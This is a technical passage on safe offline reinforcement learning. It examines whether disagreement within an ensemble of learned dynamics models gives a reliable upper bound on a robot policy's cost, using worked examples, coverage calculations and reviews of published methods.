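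Their simulations are also short, starting from recorded states and lasting one or five steps on the standard benchmark and 25 steps on one of the tasks far from the data. The model therefore never has to predict an entire episode in a single rollout. How well the penalty tracks the error over long rollouts is a separate empirical question.

### A multiplier that learns from violations

Ma and colleagues do have an admissible u for one case, an environment with a finite number of states and actions. If the data contain n records of action a in state s, they set

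u(s, a) = √( |S|/(8n) · ln(4·|S|·|A|/δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the budget under the inflated cost also meets it in reality. This u depends on the number of records and not on any disagreement between models. For an action that nobody recorded, n is 0 and u is unlimited, so the policy has to stay off the ramp. An ensemble's spread has no such built-in reaction to missing data.

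The method is extremely cautious. Ma and colleagues' test environment is an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, which gives 256 state-action combinations. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives u = 8.9/√n. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so u is uninformative until a combination has about 80 records. The whole experiment collected 15,000 records, an average of about 59 per combination. They acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint.

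In practice, they therefore add an adjustable penalty, κ/√n, to the cost of each step. With costs up to 1 and their discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical value of κ would be about 880. On the grid, they tried fixed values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In 100 random grids with 30 rounds of training each, an average of 0.7 policies broke the limit with κ = 0.1, compared with 10.2 without the penalty.

Their method, called CAP, does better than any of these by adjusting κ after each episode:

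κ ← κ + α·( J_c(π) − d ), with κ never below 0

Here α is a learning rate, and the cost of a single executed episode stands in for J_c(π) in the larger environments. κ rises if the policy went over budget and falls if it stayed under. On the grids, this version had no violations and earned nearly as much reward as the version without a penalty.

For larger environments, CAP borrows MOPO's u, and the theorem no longer applies. The results on a simulated running robot with a speed limit show how much depends on κ:

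| κ | Reward | Cost (limit 152) | Training episodes over the limit, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 1774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 1092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| adjusted | 1456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

A κ of 0.1 is too small, 1 keeps the cost well below the limit, and 10 stops the robot from running. The adjusted κ brings the cost close to the limit but allows a few violations. In a car-racing task that works from images, the adjusted version had 93 violations and a fixed κ of 1 had 30, but the fixed version earned less than a third as much reward. The penalty in that task was the variance of an ensemble's predictions, which Ma and colleagues multiplied by at least 10,000 to bring it to a similar scale.

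This tuning depends on J_c(π), which is unknown in the offline setting. With α = 0.1, a run over the ramp with a cost of 30 would raise the delivery robot's κ by 0.5, but only after the collisions had happened. With recorded data alone, κ would stay at the engineer's initial guess. Ma and colleagues leave the offline case to future work.

### Distances instead of probabilities

Total variation suits grids better than robots. If a robot moves deterministically and the model's prediction is off by a millimetre, the real and predicted distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move as well as how much of it, so the same error gives a distance of one millimetre. The multiplier then contains a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the real future cost V can change between nearby states. This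 assumes that V's rate of change has a limit, which Yu and colleagues consider generally impossible to verify offline. The assumption can also be a bad one near a ledge, where moving a millimetre may make the robot fall.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) takes this route for policies that are trained in simulators with different physical properties, such as friction, and then run on real machines. The proof uses the true distance between simulation and reality. Neither this distance nor the Lipschitz constant is known in advance, so the algorithm's penalty is instead a chosen λ times the variance of the simulators' predicted next states. On a real race car and a four-legged robot, the policies stayed within their cost limits, while policies trained without the penalty far exceeded them.

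According to an appendix, the substitution is legitimate only if the real environment is close to the average of the simulators and the variance of the predictions never falls to zero. Even then, the error bound includes a term for the gap between the simulators and reality, and this term doesn't shrink when the simulators agree. A large enough λ can cover it, but choosing λ requires knowing the gap.

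*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models whose confidence sets contain the real dynamics. With costs and the model's prior variance both at most 1, γ = 0.99 and four state variables, the multiplier is 297·β/σ, where β is the width of the confidence set and σ is the noise in the environment. If β is 2 and σ is 0.1, the multiplier is 5,940. The neural-network version uses the standard deviation across an ensemble as its measure of uncertainty. It stayed within its limits on all the tasks tested, including a real race car, but it could also switch to a cautious backup policy, so the penalty was not its only safeguard.

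### Penalising steps or comparing totals

One can run the policy separately in every ensemble member and compare the final costs, instead of penalising each step. The spread is already in units of cost, so it needs no multiplier to convert distances or probabilities.

The two approaches can give very different margins. Suppose five members predict costs of 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 at each of 100 steps, without discounting. Their totals are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, as in the robot example, with a spread of 1.41. The spread at each step is 0.0141, which also adds up to 1.41 over 100 steps. Now suppose the members swap predictions from step to step, so that each one averages 0.20 over the episode. All five totals are then 20 and their spread is zero, but the per-step spreads still add up to 1.41. When the members predict costs for the same sequence of states, the sum of the per-step spreads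 is always at least as large as the spread of the totals.

A penalty on next-state disagreement can also be large when the disagreement doesn't affect the policy's cost. If the ensemble members disagree about which side of an empty hall the robot will drift to, the penalty grows with every step, although every member predicts the same total cost. By contrast, a one-centimetre disagreement at a narrow doorway adds little to the penalty, even if the robot hits the frame in one member and passes through in the others. Running the policy separately in each member would show this difference in total cost.

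They do so only if each run stays with one member. MOPO picks a member at random for every simulated step, which mixes a persistent error in one member with the errors of the others. In the example with constant differences, the totals of these mixed runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, a tenth of the spread between the members.

Step penalties remain popular because the engineer only has to change the cost function, and the policy learns which actions to avoid. Running each ensemble member separately, by contrast, multiplies the simulation work by the number of members.

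In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M possible versions of the dynamics, run the policy in each, and require all M costs to be at most d − Δ, where d is the cost limit and Δ is a safety margin. This applies the worst-member rule to whole-policy costs, with the margin added. In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that applied the constraint only to the mean model exceeded it in both.

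The method comes with a proof, for which the samples have to come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. If the real dynamics belong to the class of functions that the process assumes, enough random draws will, with high probability, include one within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. The margin Δ covers the remaining gap:

Δ = ζ·√k·H²·c_max/σ

where k is the number of state variables, H the number of steps in an episode and σ the noise. The horizon is squared here too. For four state variables, 100 steps, costs up to 1 and noise of 0.1, a Δ of 5 requires a sample within 0.000025 of the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues note that the number of samples the proof demands can be large and that far fewer were enough in their experiments.

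They also built a version with an ensemble of neural networks and tested it on a real race car, where it stayed within its limit in three repetitions. The proof does not extend to this version, because training a handful of networks does not ensure that any of them comes close to the truth. All five members of the delivery robot's ensemble underestimate the cost. Their highest total is 22 and the true cost is 30, so Δ would have to be at least 8.

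## Why spread carries no coverage guarantee

One can construct an argument that would give the mean-plus-k rule and the worst-member rule a stated coverage, but it needs four premises:

1. The members' predictions are draws from one distribution.
2. The true cost J_c behaves like one more draw from that distribution.
3. The engineer chose k or M to match the coverage that the bound is supposed to have.
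4. The engineer fixed the policy before training the ensemble that judges it.

### If all four premises held

If the M predictions and the true cost were exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability, each of the M + 1 numbers would be equally likely to be the highest. The true cost would then exceed every prediction with probability 1/(M + 1), so the worst-member rule would have a coverage of M/(M + 1). Five members would give 83 percent coverage, 19 would give 95 percent, and 99 would give 99 percent. This holds for any shape of distribution, and the draws don't have to be independent.

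The mean-plus-k rule needs to know more about the distribution. If it is normal with standard deviation σ, the difference J_c − m has variance σ²·(1 + 1/M), because the mean of M draws is itself slightly off. The spread is also only an estimate of σ. Taking both into account leads to Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom:

coverage = P( t ≤ k·√((M − 1)/(M + 1)) )

With five members and k = 2, the threshold is 1.63 and the coverage is about 91 percent.

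| Members M | Coverage, worst member | Coverage, k = 2, normal draws | k for 95 percent, normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 91% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 91% | 95% | 2.0 |
| 19 | 95% | 96% | 1.8 |

By the same formula, Wu and colleagues' setting of k = 0.5 with four critics would give 64 percent coverage if everything else were ideal. This figure is only a guide, because their critics evaluate individual actions rather than whole policies.

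Without the normal assumption, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage requires k = √19, or about 4.4, because Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a value k or more standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²). The guarantee holds only if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, which takes a very large ensemble. With five members, no k can guarantee more than 83 percent coverage for every distribution. The true cost is higher than all five predictions one time in six, and if the distribution has extremely heavy tails, it can then exceed them by any multiple of their spread.

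For the delivery robot, k = 4.36 gives a bound of 26.2. That is over the budget of 25, so the owner would correctly reject the policy, but the bound is still 3.8 below the true cost of 30.

An engineer can satisfy two of the premises by design. Members trained on the same data with independent random seeds are independent draws from one distribution, conditional on those data, and the table shows how to choose k or M. The premises about the true cost and the choice of policy are much harder to justify.

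### The identity that links spread and error

An exact formula relates the spread to the errors of the members. The difference between the true cost and one member's prediction has two parts:

J_c − xᵢ = (J_c − m) − (xᵢ − m)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is −2·(J_c − m) times the average of xᵢ − m, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

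average of (J_c − xᵢ)² = (J_c − m)² + s²

or, rearranged,

(J_c − m)² = average of (J_c − xᵢ)² − s²

The squared error of the ensemble mean is the average squared error of the members minus the squared spread. This holds without any assumptions about the members. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this ambiguity decomposition to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages as well. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), it is the bias-variance decomposition applied to a finite set of models instead of all possible training sets.

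In the robot example, the members' errors are 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8. The average of their squares is 102. Subtracting the squared spread, 2, leaves 100, which is the square of the cost error, 10.

The squared error of the mean cannot be negative, so the spread is never larger than the members' root-mean-square error, which is √102 ≈ 10.1 here. The spread is therefore a lower bound on how wrong the members typically are, but it puts no upper limit on how wrong their mean is. If the true cost were 20, the same five predictions would have an average squared error of 2, and the squared error of their mean would be 2 − 2 = 0. The identity holds for any true cost, and the spread does not depend on that cost.

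Because the formula subtracts the spread, a larger spread means a *more* accurate mean for a given average error of the members. The members' errors cancel out better, which is the usual reason for averaging models. The safety rules assume the opposite, that a larger spread accompanies a larger error. That can also be true if the members' errors grow faster than the spread, but showing it requires evidence about the ensemble, because it doesn't follow from the formula.

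One could try to estimate the missing term, the members' average squared error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a paper on networks that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms, points out that some members already contain such an estimate. Each of these has a second output, trained to match the squared error of its prediction. But this output approximates the local average of the squared errors on the training data, and the robot's records contain nothing from the ramp, so there are no errors there to train it on. The paper calls ensemble disagreement a "generally partial estimate of reducible error".

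### One dataset and two environments

A better formula for the bound cannot solve this problem with the same data. Suppose two warehouses differ only at the loading ramp. In the first, the ramp is clear and the new policy's true cost is 20. In the second, collisions on the ramp raise that cost to 30. The policy that made the recordings always drove around the ramp, so both warehouses produce the same records with the same probabilities.

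An upper bound U computed from the records, by any procedure, has 95 percent coverage in the second warehouse only if it is at least 30 for 95 percent of the datasets that could arise there. The same datasets arise equally often in the first warehouse, so U must also be at least 30 there 95 percent of the time, even though the true cost is only 20.

An ensemble whose bounds cluster around 22.8 has nearly full coverage in the first warehouse and almost none in the second. If a third warehouse had a ramp that added 60, a bound valid in all three would have to be 80. Somebody has to assume how bad a ramp to allow for, because the records contain no information about it.

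Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this with a minimal example. Every training record comes from one region, where the outcome is a fair coin toss. In a second region, which the records don't cover, a hidden bit decides the outcome. Adding more records from the first region leaves the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, but a single observation from the second region would remove it. Young concludes that such uncertainty calls for data from a different source. The robot's owner would learn more from a few supervised trips over the ramp than from another year of recordings.

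Very rare visits are almost as bad as none. If the recorded policy used the ramp once in 100,000 steps on average, a dataset of 50,000 steps would have a 61 percent chance of containing no ramp record. Young derives the same pattern for the hidden bit. The uncertainty eventually shrinks, but the number of records needed is inversely proportional to the share of visits.

### What a new random seed measures

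Coverage refers to repetitions in which somebody collects the data again and retrains the ensemble. Members that differ only in their random seeds reproduce just the retraining. The variance of a trained network's prediction therefore has two parts:

total variance = V_seed + V_data

V_seed is the variance between seeds when the data stay the same, averaged over datasets. V_data is the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds. With M members, the squared spread is on average V_seed·(M − 1)/M, which does not depend on V_data. The variance of the ensemble's mean across repetitions is V_data + V_seed/M. The spread therefore measures only seed variation, nearly all of which averaging removes from the mean of a large ensemble.

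Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split ensemble disagreement into a part from seeds and a part from the data on four classification tasks involving photographs, skin lesions and news articles. For each task, they trained one ensemble on the full dataset and another on each of several reweighted versions of it. They measured disagreement with entropies, not variances. The part from the data was smaller in every task, at 0.21 to 0.55 times the part from seeds. The disagreement of an ordinary ensemble correlated strongly with the seed part, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.96.

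One explanation for why ensembles work so well is that seeds account for most of the uncertainty. A rough calculation supports this for ordinary cases. If the variance from the data, V_data, is 2 and the variance from the seeds, V_seed, is 4, the mean of five members has a standard deviation of √2.8 ≈ 1.67 between repetitions, and the spread is about √3.2 ≈ 1.79. The spread is about the right size, but only because of the ratio between the two variances. If V_data were 4 and V_seed were 1, the mean would have a standard deviation of 2.05 and the spread would be only 0.89, and training more members would hardly change either.

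Their theory also assumes a large amount of data and a model that can represent the true relationship exactly, which they acknowledge can be unrealistic for neural networks. Both variances leave out any error that is the same in every repetition. If the recording policy always avoids the ramp, every new set of recordings will lack the collisions, so V_data doesn't include the resulting error either.

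In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained networks on 20 independent datasets from a simulated problem, with 10 seeds each, to get a reference value for the total variance. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks captured only the variance due to the seed, and ensembles that resample the data also fell short of the total. In one region, where the true curve oscillates rapidly, the networks smoothed over the oscillations and were clearly wrong, yet their disagreement stayed low. For safety-critical applications, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

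(Bootstrap confidence intervals, which read a percentile off many resampled estimates, are a different procedure with its own conditions. Hanna and colleagues call theirs "semi-safe" because they have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.)

### A spread that ignores the recorded costs

For very wide neural networks, theory gives an exact formula for each ensemble member's prediction after training, and under this formula the recorded costs do not affect the spread of the predictions.

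A linear model with two weights shows why. Let each member predict a cost of a·(distance on the ordinary floor) + b·(distance on the ramp), starting from its own random values of a and b. The records determine a, so all members learn the same value. No record involves the ramp, so training never changes b. For a policy that drives one unit of distance on the ramp, the spread between members is therefore α, the standard deviation of the starting values of b, whether the ramp is harmless or dangerous.

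Young proves this for any linear model with more weights than records. The variance of the predictions is α² times the squared length of the part of the input orthogonal to every recorded input. If the true weights came from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would have τ² in place of α². The ensemble's spread is therefore off by a factor of α/τ, which can be arbitrarily large or small. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 records and 256 members, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9 percent.

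Wide neural networks behave in a similar way, because their weights move so little during training that the network is approximately linear in them. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained network's prediction for an input x as

f(x) = w(x)·Y + [ f₀(x) − w(x)·f₀(X) ]

X is the set of recorded inputs, Y is the set of recorded targets (here, costs), and f₀ is the random function the network computes before training. The weights w(x), one per record, express how similar x is to the recorded inputs and depend only on the inputs and the network's structure. The first term is the same for every member. The part in brackets differs between members because f₀ does, and it contains no costs.

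Multiplying every recorded cost by ten would therefore multiply the mean prediction by ten and leave the spread unchanged. In the robot example, the mean would go from 20 to 200 and the true cost from 30 to 300, but the spread would still be 1.41, so the bound for k = 2 would be 202.8. A margin whose size relative to the cost depends on the unit of cost cannot have fixed coverage.

Stopping training early doesn't help. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) notes that at every moment of training, each member's predictions are a linear function of its initial predictions, plus a shift that is the same for all members.

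In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) use the same property. Because the variance of an infinitely large ensemble depends only on inputs, they train a single network to predict it, without training an ensemble. In tests, this network was about as good as real ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images, and it guided exploration well in a video game. Spread can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, but converting an input's unfamiliarity into its cost requires information about costs.

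The result is exact only for infinitely wide networks that train on the same data with a squared-error loss and very small steps. If the data is resampled for each member, the members train on different costs, so their spread depends on those costs. Networks of ordinary width also adapt their internal features to the costs. Each cost critic learns partly from its own predictions for the next state, so the targets differ between members. The limit therefore doesn't predict the spread of a real cost ensemble, but it shows that an ensemble trained exactly by the standard method can still produce a margin unrelated to the size of the costs.

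Disagreement can also disappear while the uncertainty remains. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the hidden-bit problem, in a variant where the bit determined the outcome only 90 percent of the time. The training data also included outcomes from the second region, half pointing one way and half the other. The best possible prediction there was 50:50, so all the networks learned to make it, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. The true uncertainty about the bit's effect stayed at 0.368.

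### Choosing the policy after seeing the bound

Even a bound that covers the true cost of a given policy 95 percent of the time loses that coverage if the policy is chosen because its bound is low. Suppose 100 candidate policies are all over budget, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing because its bound falls below the budget. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. On average five will pass, and any policy the owner approves will be over budget.

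The standard correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each bound may then fail only 0.05 percent of the time. This works even if the failures are not independent, but the worst-member rule would need 1,999 members, and a very large ensemble with normal draws would need k = 3.3 instead of 1.6. The correction also requires a list of candidates. Reinforcement learning provides no obvious number to divide by, because it adjusts a policy through thousands of small updates, each of which can exploit an error in the bound.

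A larger multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) explain why in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, for methods that subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward. With a small multiplier, the policy exploits errors in the reward estimate. With a very large one, the reward hardly matters and training favors the lowest estimated uncertainty, which leads the policy to places where that estimate is too low by chance. No value in between is guaranteed to avoid both problems. If the robot's five ensemble members happened to agree about an unrecorded shortcut, raising k would make the shortcut score better relative to the alternatives.

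Their own method uses the uncertainty to limit how far the new policy may depart from the recorded one. At the strictest setting, it imitates the recorded policy, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. On two simple control problems and several Atari games, it consistently did better than a method that subtracts a penalty based on the same estimates. It is a safer way to use an imperfect spread, but it still does not give a bound on cost.

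An engineer can restore the premise by learning the policy from one part of the recordings and then training a fresh ensemble on the other, so that the policy is fixed before the second ensemble exists. This halves the data available for each step, and the second ensemble has no more information about the ramp than the first.

### The Bayesian defence

A reasonable Bayesian argument supports treating the true cost as one more draw. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If each ensemble member is an independent sample from the posterior, then the true environment and the M members all have the same distribution given the data. The true cost and the M predictions are then exchangeable, so the worst-member rule has coverage of at least M/(M + 1).

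Ordinary ensembles don't meet this condition. He and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, a normally trained network is not a sample from any posterior of the usual kind, because its random starting function varies too little compared with what training can change. They therefore add a second, untrained random function to each member. Training fits the sum to the records, so the members still match them, but they disagree more away from the records because their added functions differ. He and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, each modified member is an exact posterior sample and the ensemble's predictions are more conservative than a standard ensemble's.

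The idea builds on work by Osband and colleagues on randomised priors in reinforcement learning. For noisy data, it also requires adding fresh noise to each member's targets and a penalty that ties the member to its own random starting point. The method is exact only if the model is linear in its weights, as very wide networks approximately are. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used an ensemble with randomised priors to estimate uncertainty, and they state that their estimates lack the guarantees available for small problems where one can count visits.

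In the two-weight example, the members' random values of b are correct posterior samples if α describes what the engineer believed about ramps before seeing any data. With α = 5, a ramp that adds 10 is unusual but possible, at two standard deviations from the mean. With α = 1, it is ten standard deviations from the mean. Engineers normally choose the scale of the starting weights to make training run smoothly, and they have no reason to expect that scale to match how much a loading ramp might add.

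Even if the prior is reasonable and the members are perfect samples from it, the coverage is an average over the environments that the prior allows, and it can be much lower in some of them. Suppose the prior gives a 4 percent chance that the ramp adds 10 to a cost of 20. The records don't involve the ramp, so the posterior probability is still 4 percent, and each member independently predicts 30 with that probability and 20 otherwise. With 19 members, the chance that at least one predicts 30 is 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or 54 percent. The highest prediction therefore covers the true cost every time in warehouses with a harmless ramp, but only 54 percent of the time in warehouses with a dangerous one. The average coverage is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.54, or 98 percent.

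A company with thousands of different warehouses might be satisfied with 98 percent, if the prior correctly describes them. But for the owner of a single warehouse with a dangerous ramp, the bound fails nearly half the time. A Bayesian would reply that 98 percent is still the right degree of confidence given the prior, because the owner doesn't know which kind of warehouse it is. That argument doesn't guarantee the coverage defined at the beginning, which concerns repetitions in one real environment.

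### The worst model that the data allow

A different construction does guarantee it. Instead of taking the highest cost from a few models that fit well, one takes the highest cost from *every* model that the data cannot rule out. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, develop this for rewards. Translated into costs, the procedure is:

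1. Choose a class of candidate models of the environment.
2. Find the model in the class that makes the recorded transitions most probable.
3. Keep every model whose predictions, averaged over the recorded states and actions, are within a certain distance of the best one. The distance depends on the amount of data, the size of the class and the permitted error rate δ.
4. For any policy, take the highest cost that it has in any of the remaining models.

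If the class contains the true environment, then with probability at least 1 − δ the remaining set contains it too. When it does, every policy's highest cost across the set is at least its true cost. Because this depends only on the set containing the true environment, the bound holds with the same probability however many policies the engineer compares and however the final one was found.

Step 3 measures distance only at recorded states and actions, so a model that predicts constant collisions on the ramp is exactly as close to the best model as one that predicts none. If the class includes a model that predicts these collisions, it stays in the set and the bound rises. An ensemble's members, by contrast, all come from the same training, which does not search for models that predict collisions on the ramp.

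*DOPE* and its successor apply the same principle to policies that explore while they learn, in environments with a finite number of states. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and puts an interval around every estimated probability. The intervals are wide where there are few visits, and with a stated probability they contain all the true values in every episode. The algorithm then adds two margins to the estimated cost of each step, one for uncertainty about the cost and one for uncertainty about the transitions, and looks for policies that meet the budget with these margins included. With high probability, no policy that it runs exceeds the budget. It has to start with a policy already known to be safe, because the intervals are too wide at first to certify anything.

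These guarantees have a high price. In Bura and colleagues' formula, the margin for transitions is at least

H·S·14L/(3n), with L = ln(2·S·A·H·K/δ)

per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes and n is the number of visits. Take a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, 100 steps per episode, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. L is then 20.7. Even for an action that the robot took in the same state and at the same step in all 1,000 episodes, the margin is about 620 per step, whereas a whole episode can cost at most 100.

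*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the factor H in the leading term to a multiple of √H, which is an improvement for very large amounts of data. But its margin also contains a term of at least 10⁴·H²·S²·ln²(HSAK/δ)/n, whose numerator is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ for the same grid.

Uehara and Sun's approach works for any class of models, not only for finite environments, but it has costs of its own. The distance between the pessimistic estimate and the truth is at most a constant times

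√( C·ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n ) / (1 − γ)²

where |𝓜| is the number of models in the class, and C measures how much worse the models can be where the new policy goes than where the recordings were made. Take γ = 0.99, a class of 24 million models, δ = 0.05, and a policy that goes exactly where the recorded one did, so that C = 1. If the unspecified constant is also 1, guaranteeing an estimate within 5 of the truth takes about 80 million records. For a policy that uses the ramp, C can be infinite, and then the formula gives no limit on how pessimistic the estimate may be.

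The class must also contain the true environment, which nobody can verify from the records. Step 4 requires searching the set for the worst model for each policy under consideration, which is difficult for large neural networks. Uehara and Sun offer a Bayesian alternative that avoids this search by sampling models from a posterior, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

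## How spread compares with true error away from the data

Guaranteed bounds are usually too wide or too hard to compute, so engineers keep using ensembles and hope that the spread is roughly as large as the error. Researchers can check this in a simulator or on held-out recordings, where they know the true outcome. Most check predictions of the next state rather than the policy's cost, J_c, because every simulated step provides another state to compare, while each policy has only one J_c. These tests still matter for cost because a rollout's predicted cost depends on the states in it.

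### Tests on simulated robots

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty on two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged jumper Hopper. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In one test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot.

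The other test used policies that exploit the model. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the ensemble without any penalty for uncertainty and picked five whose reward the model greatly overestimated. They ran these policies in the model, then replayed each state and action in the simulator to get the true next state. This test is closer to practice, because training has already steered the policies towards model errors that raise their predicted reward.

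Each cell of the table gives the rank correlation with the squared error of the predicted state, followed by the ordinary linear correlation.

| Measure of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
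| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Largest standard deviation predicted by a member (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |

The "ensemble standard deviation" in the first row combines the spread s with the noise that each member predicts. The second row includes only disagreement, and its results are nearly the same.

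The ranking on Hopper was as good for exploiting policies as for other policies' data, but on HalfCheetah the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for exploiting policies. Lu and colleagues call some of the penalties "surprisingly successful" at capturing the model's errors, but conclude from the HalfCheetah result that the field needs penalties that better detect the errors that arise in actual use.

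Neither correlation shows whether the spread is the same size as the error. The linear correlation indicates whether multiplying the spread by a constant could give an estimate of the error. At 0.55, a straight line accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in squared error. Using the ensemble's variance instead of its standard deviation, so that both quantities are squared, hardly changes this.

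The best penalty weight also varied a lot between datasets. Lu and colleagues searched for the weight, rollout length, ensemble size and type of penalty that gave the best policies on each dataset. For two of the Hopper datasets, which had the same robot and reward, the best settings used the ensemble standard deviation and rollouts of similar length, 47 and 42 steps. But the best weight was 4.46 for one and 37.28 for the other, so a weight tuned on the first would have been off by a factor of eight on the second. The search also relied on running policies in the simulator, which the offline setting rules out.

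Engineers who only want to catch the worst errors may not need to know their exact size. Lu and colleagues noticed that errors came in spikes during a rollout rather than growing steadily, and that the model could recover from these spikes. They therefore treated the largest errors as events to detect. A step with an error in the top 1 percent had a higher ensemble standard deviation than an ordinary step 93 percent of the time. But false alarms were common because such steps are rare. Averaged over the possible alarm thresholds, only about a quarter of the alarms identified one of these steps.

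The same measure was worse at detecting states and actions far from the recorded data. Lu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because a model can be accurate away from that data, and a policy should be free to go there. At the delivery robot's loading ramp, though, low disagreement would be harmful.

Ensembles remain a common choice. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one because recent studies found ensembles more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives. Ensembles could still be badly calibrated, however, and the paper acknowledges that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics out of distribution and that penalties based on it need careful tuning.

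### Distance to the nearest record

An engineer can also look for unfamiliar states directly, by measuring how far a simulated step is from the nearest recorded step. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one list of numbers and finds the most similar record. It measures uncertainty as the logarithm of 1 plus the distance to that record.

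Qiao and colleagues tested the distance on 15 D4RL datasets with policies trained without a penalty, using 10,000 simulated steps for each dataset. Its rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the largest difference between two ensemble members, and was the highest of the measures tested on 11 of the 15 datasets. They compared the distance with three ensemble measures, but not with the ensemble standard deviation, which Lu and colleagues had found to perform best.

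Much of this success depends on including the predicted next state. Without it, the average rank correlation on six of the datasets dropped from 0.83 to 0.63. A likely reason is that a badly wrong prediction, such as one that puts a leg in an impossible position, often looks unlike anything the robot has done.

Like spread, distance can flag the ramp as unfamiliar but can't indicate how much collisions there would cost.

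Distance did worse than disagreement in a more recent study, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), which tested models that predict a compressed internal representation of the environment. For three TD-MPC2 models, the rank correlation with the error was 0.776 for ensemble disagreement and 0.521 for distance from the training data. For three LeWorldModel models, which learn from video, the correlations were 0.417 and 0.140. In both cases, combining the two signals in equal parts was slightly worse than using disagreement alone. Vakalis used different models and a different definition of distance from Qiao and colleagues, so we can't tell from these results which signal is better in general. But an engineer can't assume that adding a distance term will correct an ensemble's error estimates.

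Vakalis also found a case in which disagreement no longer ranked the errors. With five models of a third type, PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error when the simulated robot acted as a trained policy would. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and disagreement ranked the errors less well as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

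A new policy in the offline setting lies between these extremes, since it is neither random nor the policy that made the recordings. Vakalis recommends treating disagreement as informative only near the training data and states that the results do not calibrate disagreement.

### A robot model with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Singh (2026) tested scale in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* by comparing the size of the spread with the size of the error for a published model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) developed the model in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* to train policies from recordings. It has five members, and the training subtracts their spread from the policy's reward. Li and colleagues claim only that the spread follows the trend of the error, not that it is a calibrated interval.

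Singh used the ten 20-second recordings that came with the code and divided them into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. After 32 steps of real history, the model had to continue from its own predictions. Singh then checked, for each step and each of 45 state variables, whether the true value was within one spread of the predicted mean. If the errors followed a normal distribution and the spread had the right size, this would happen 68 percent of the time. (This share of individual predictions is also called coverage, but it is different from the coverage of a bound on J_c.)

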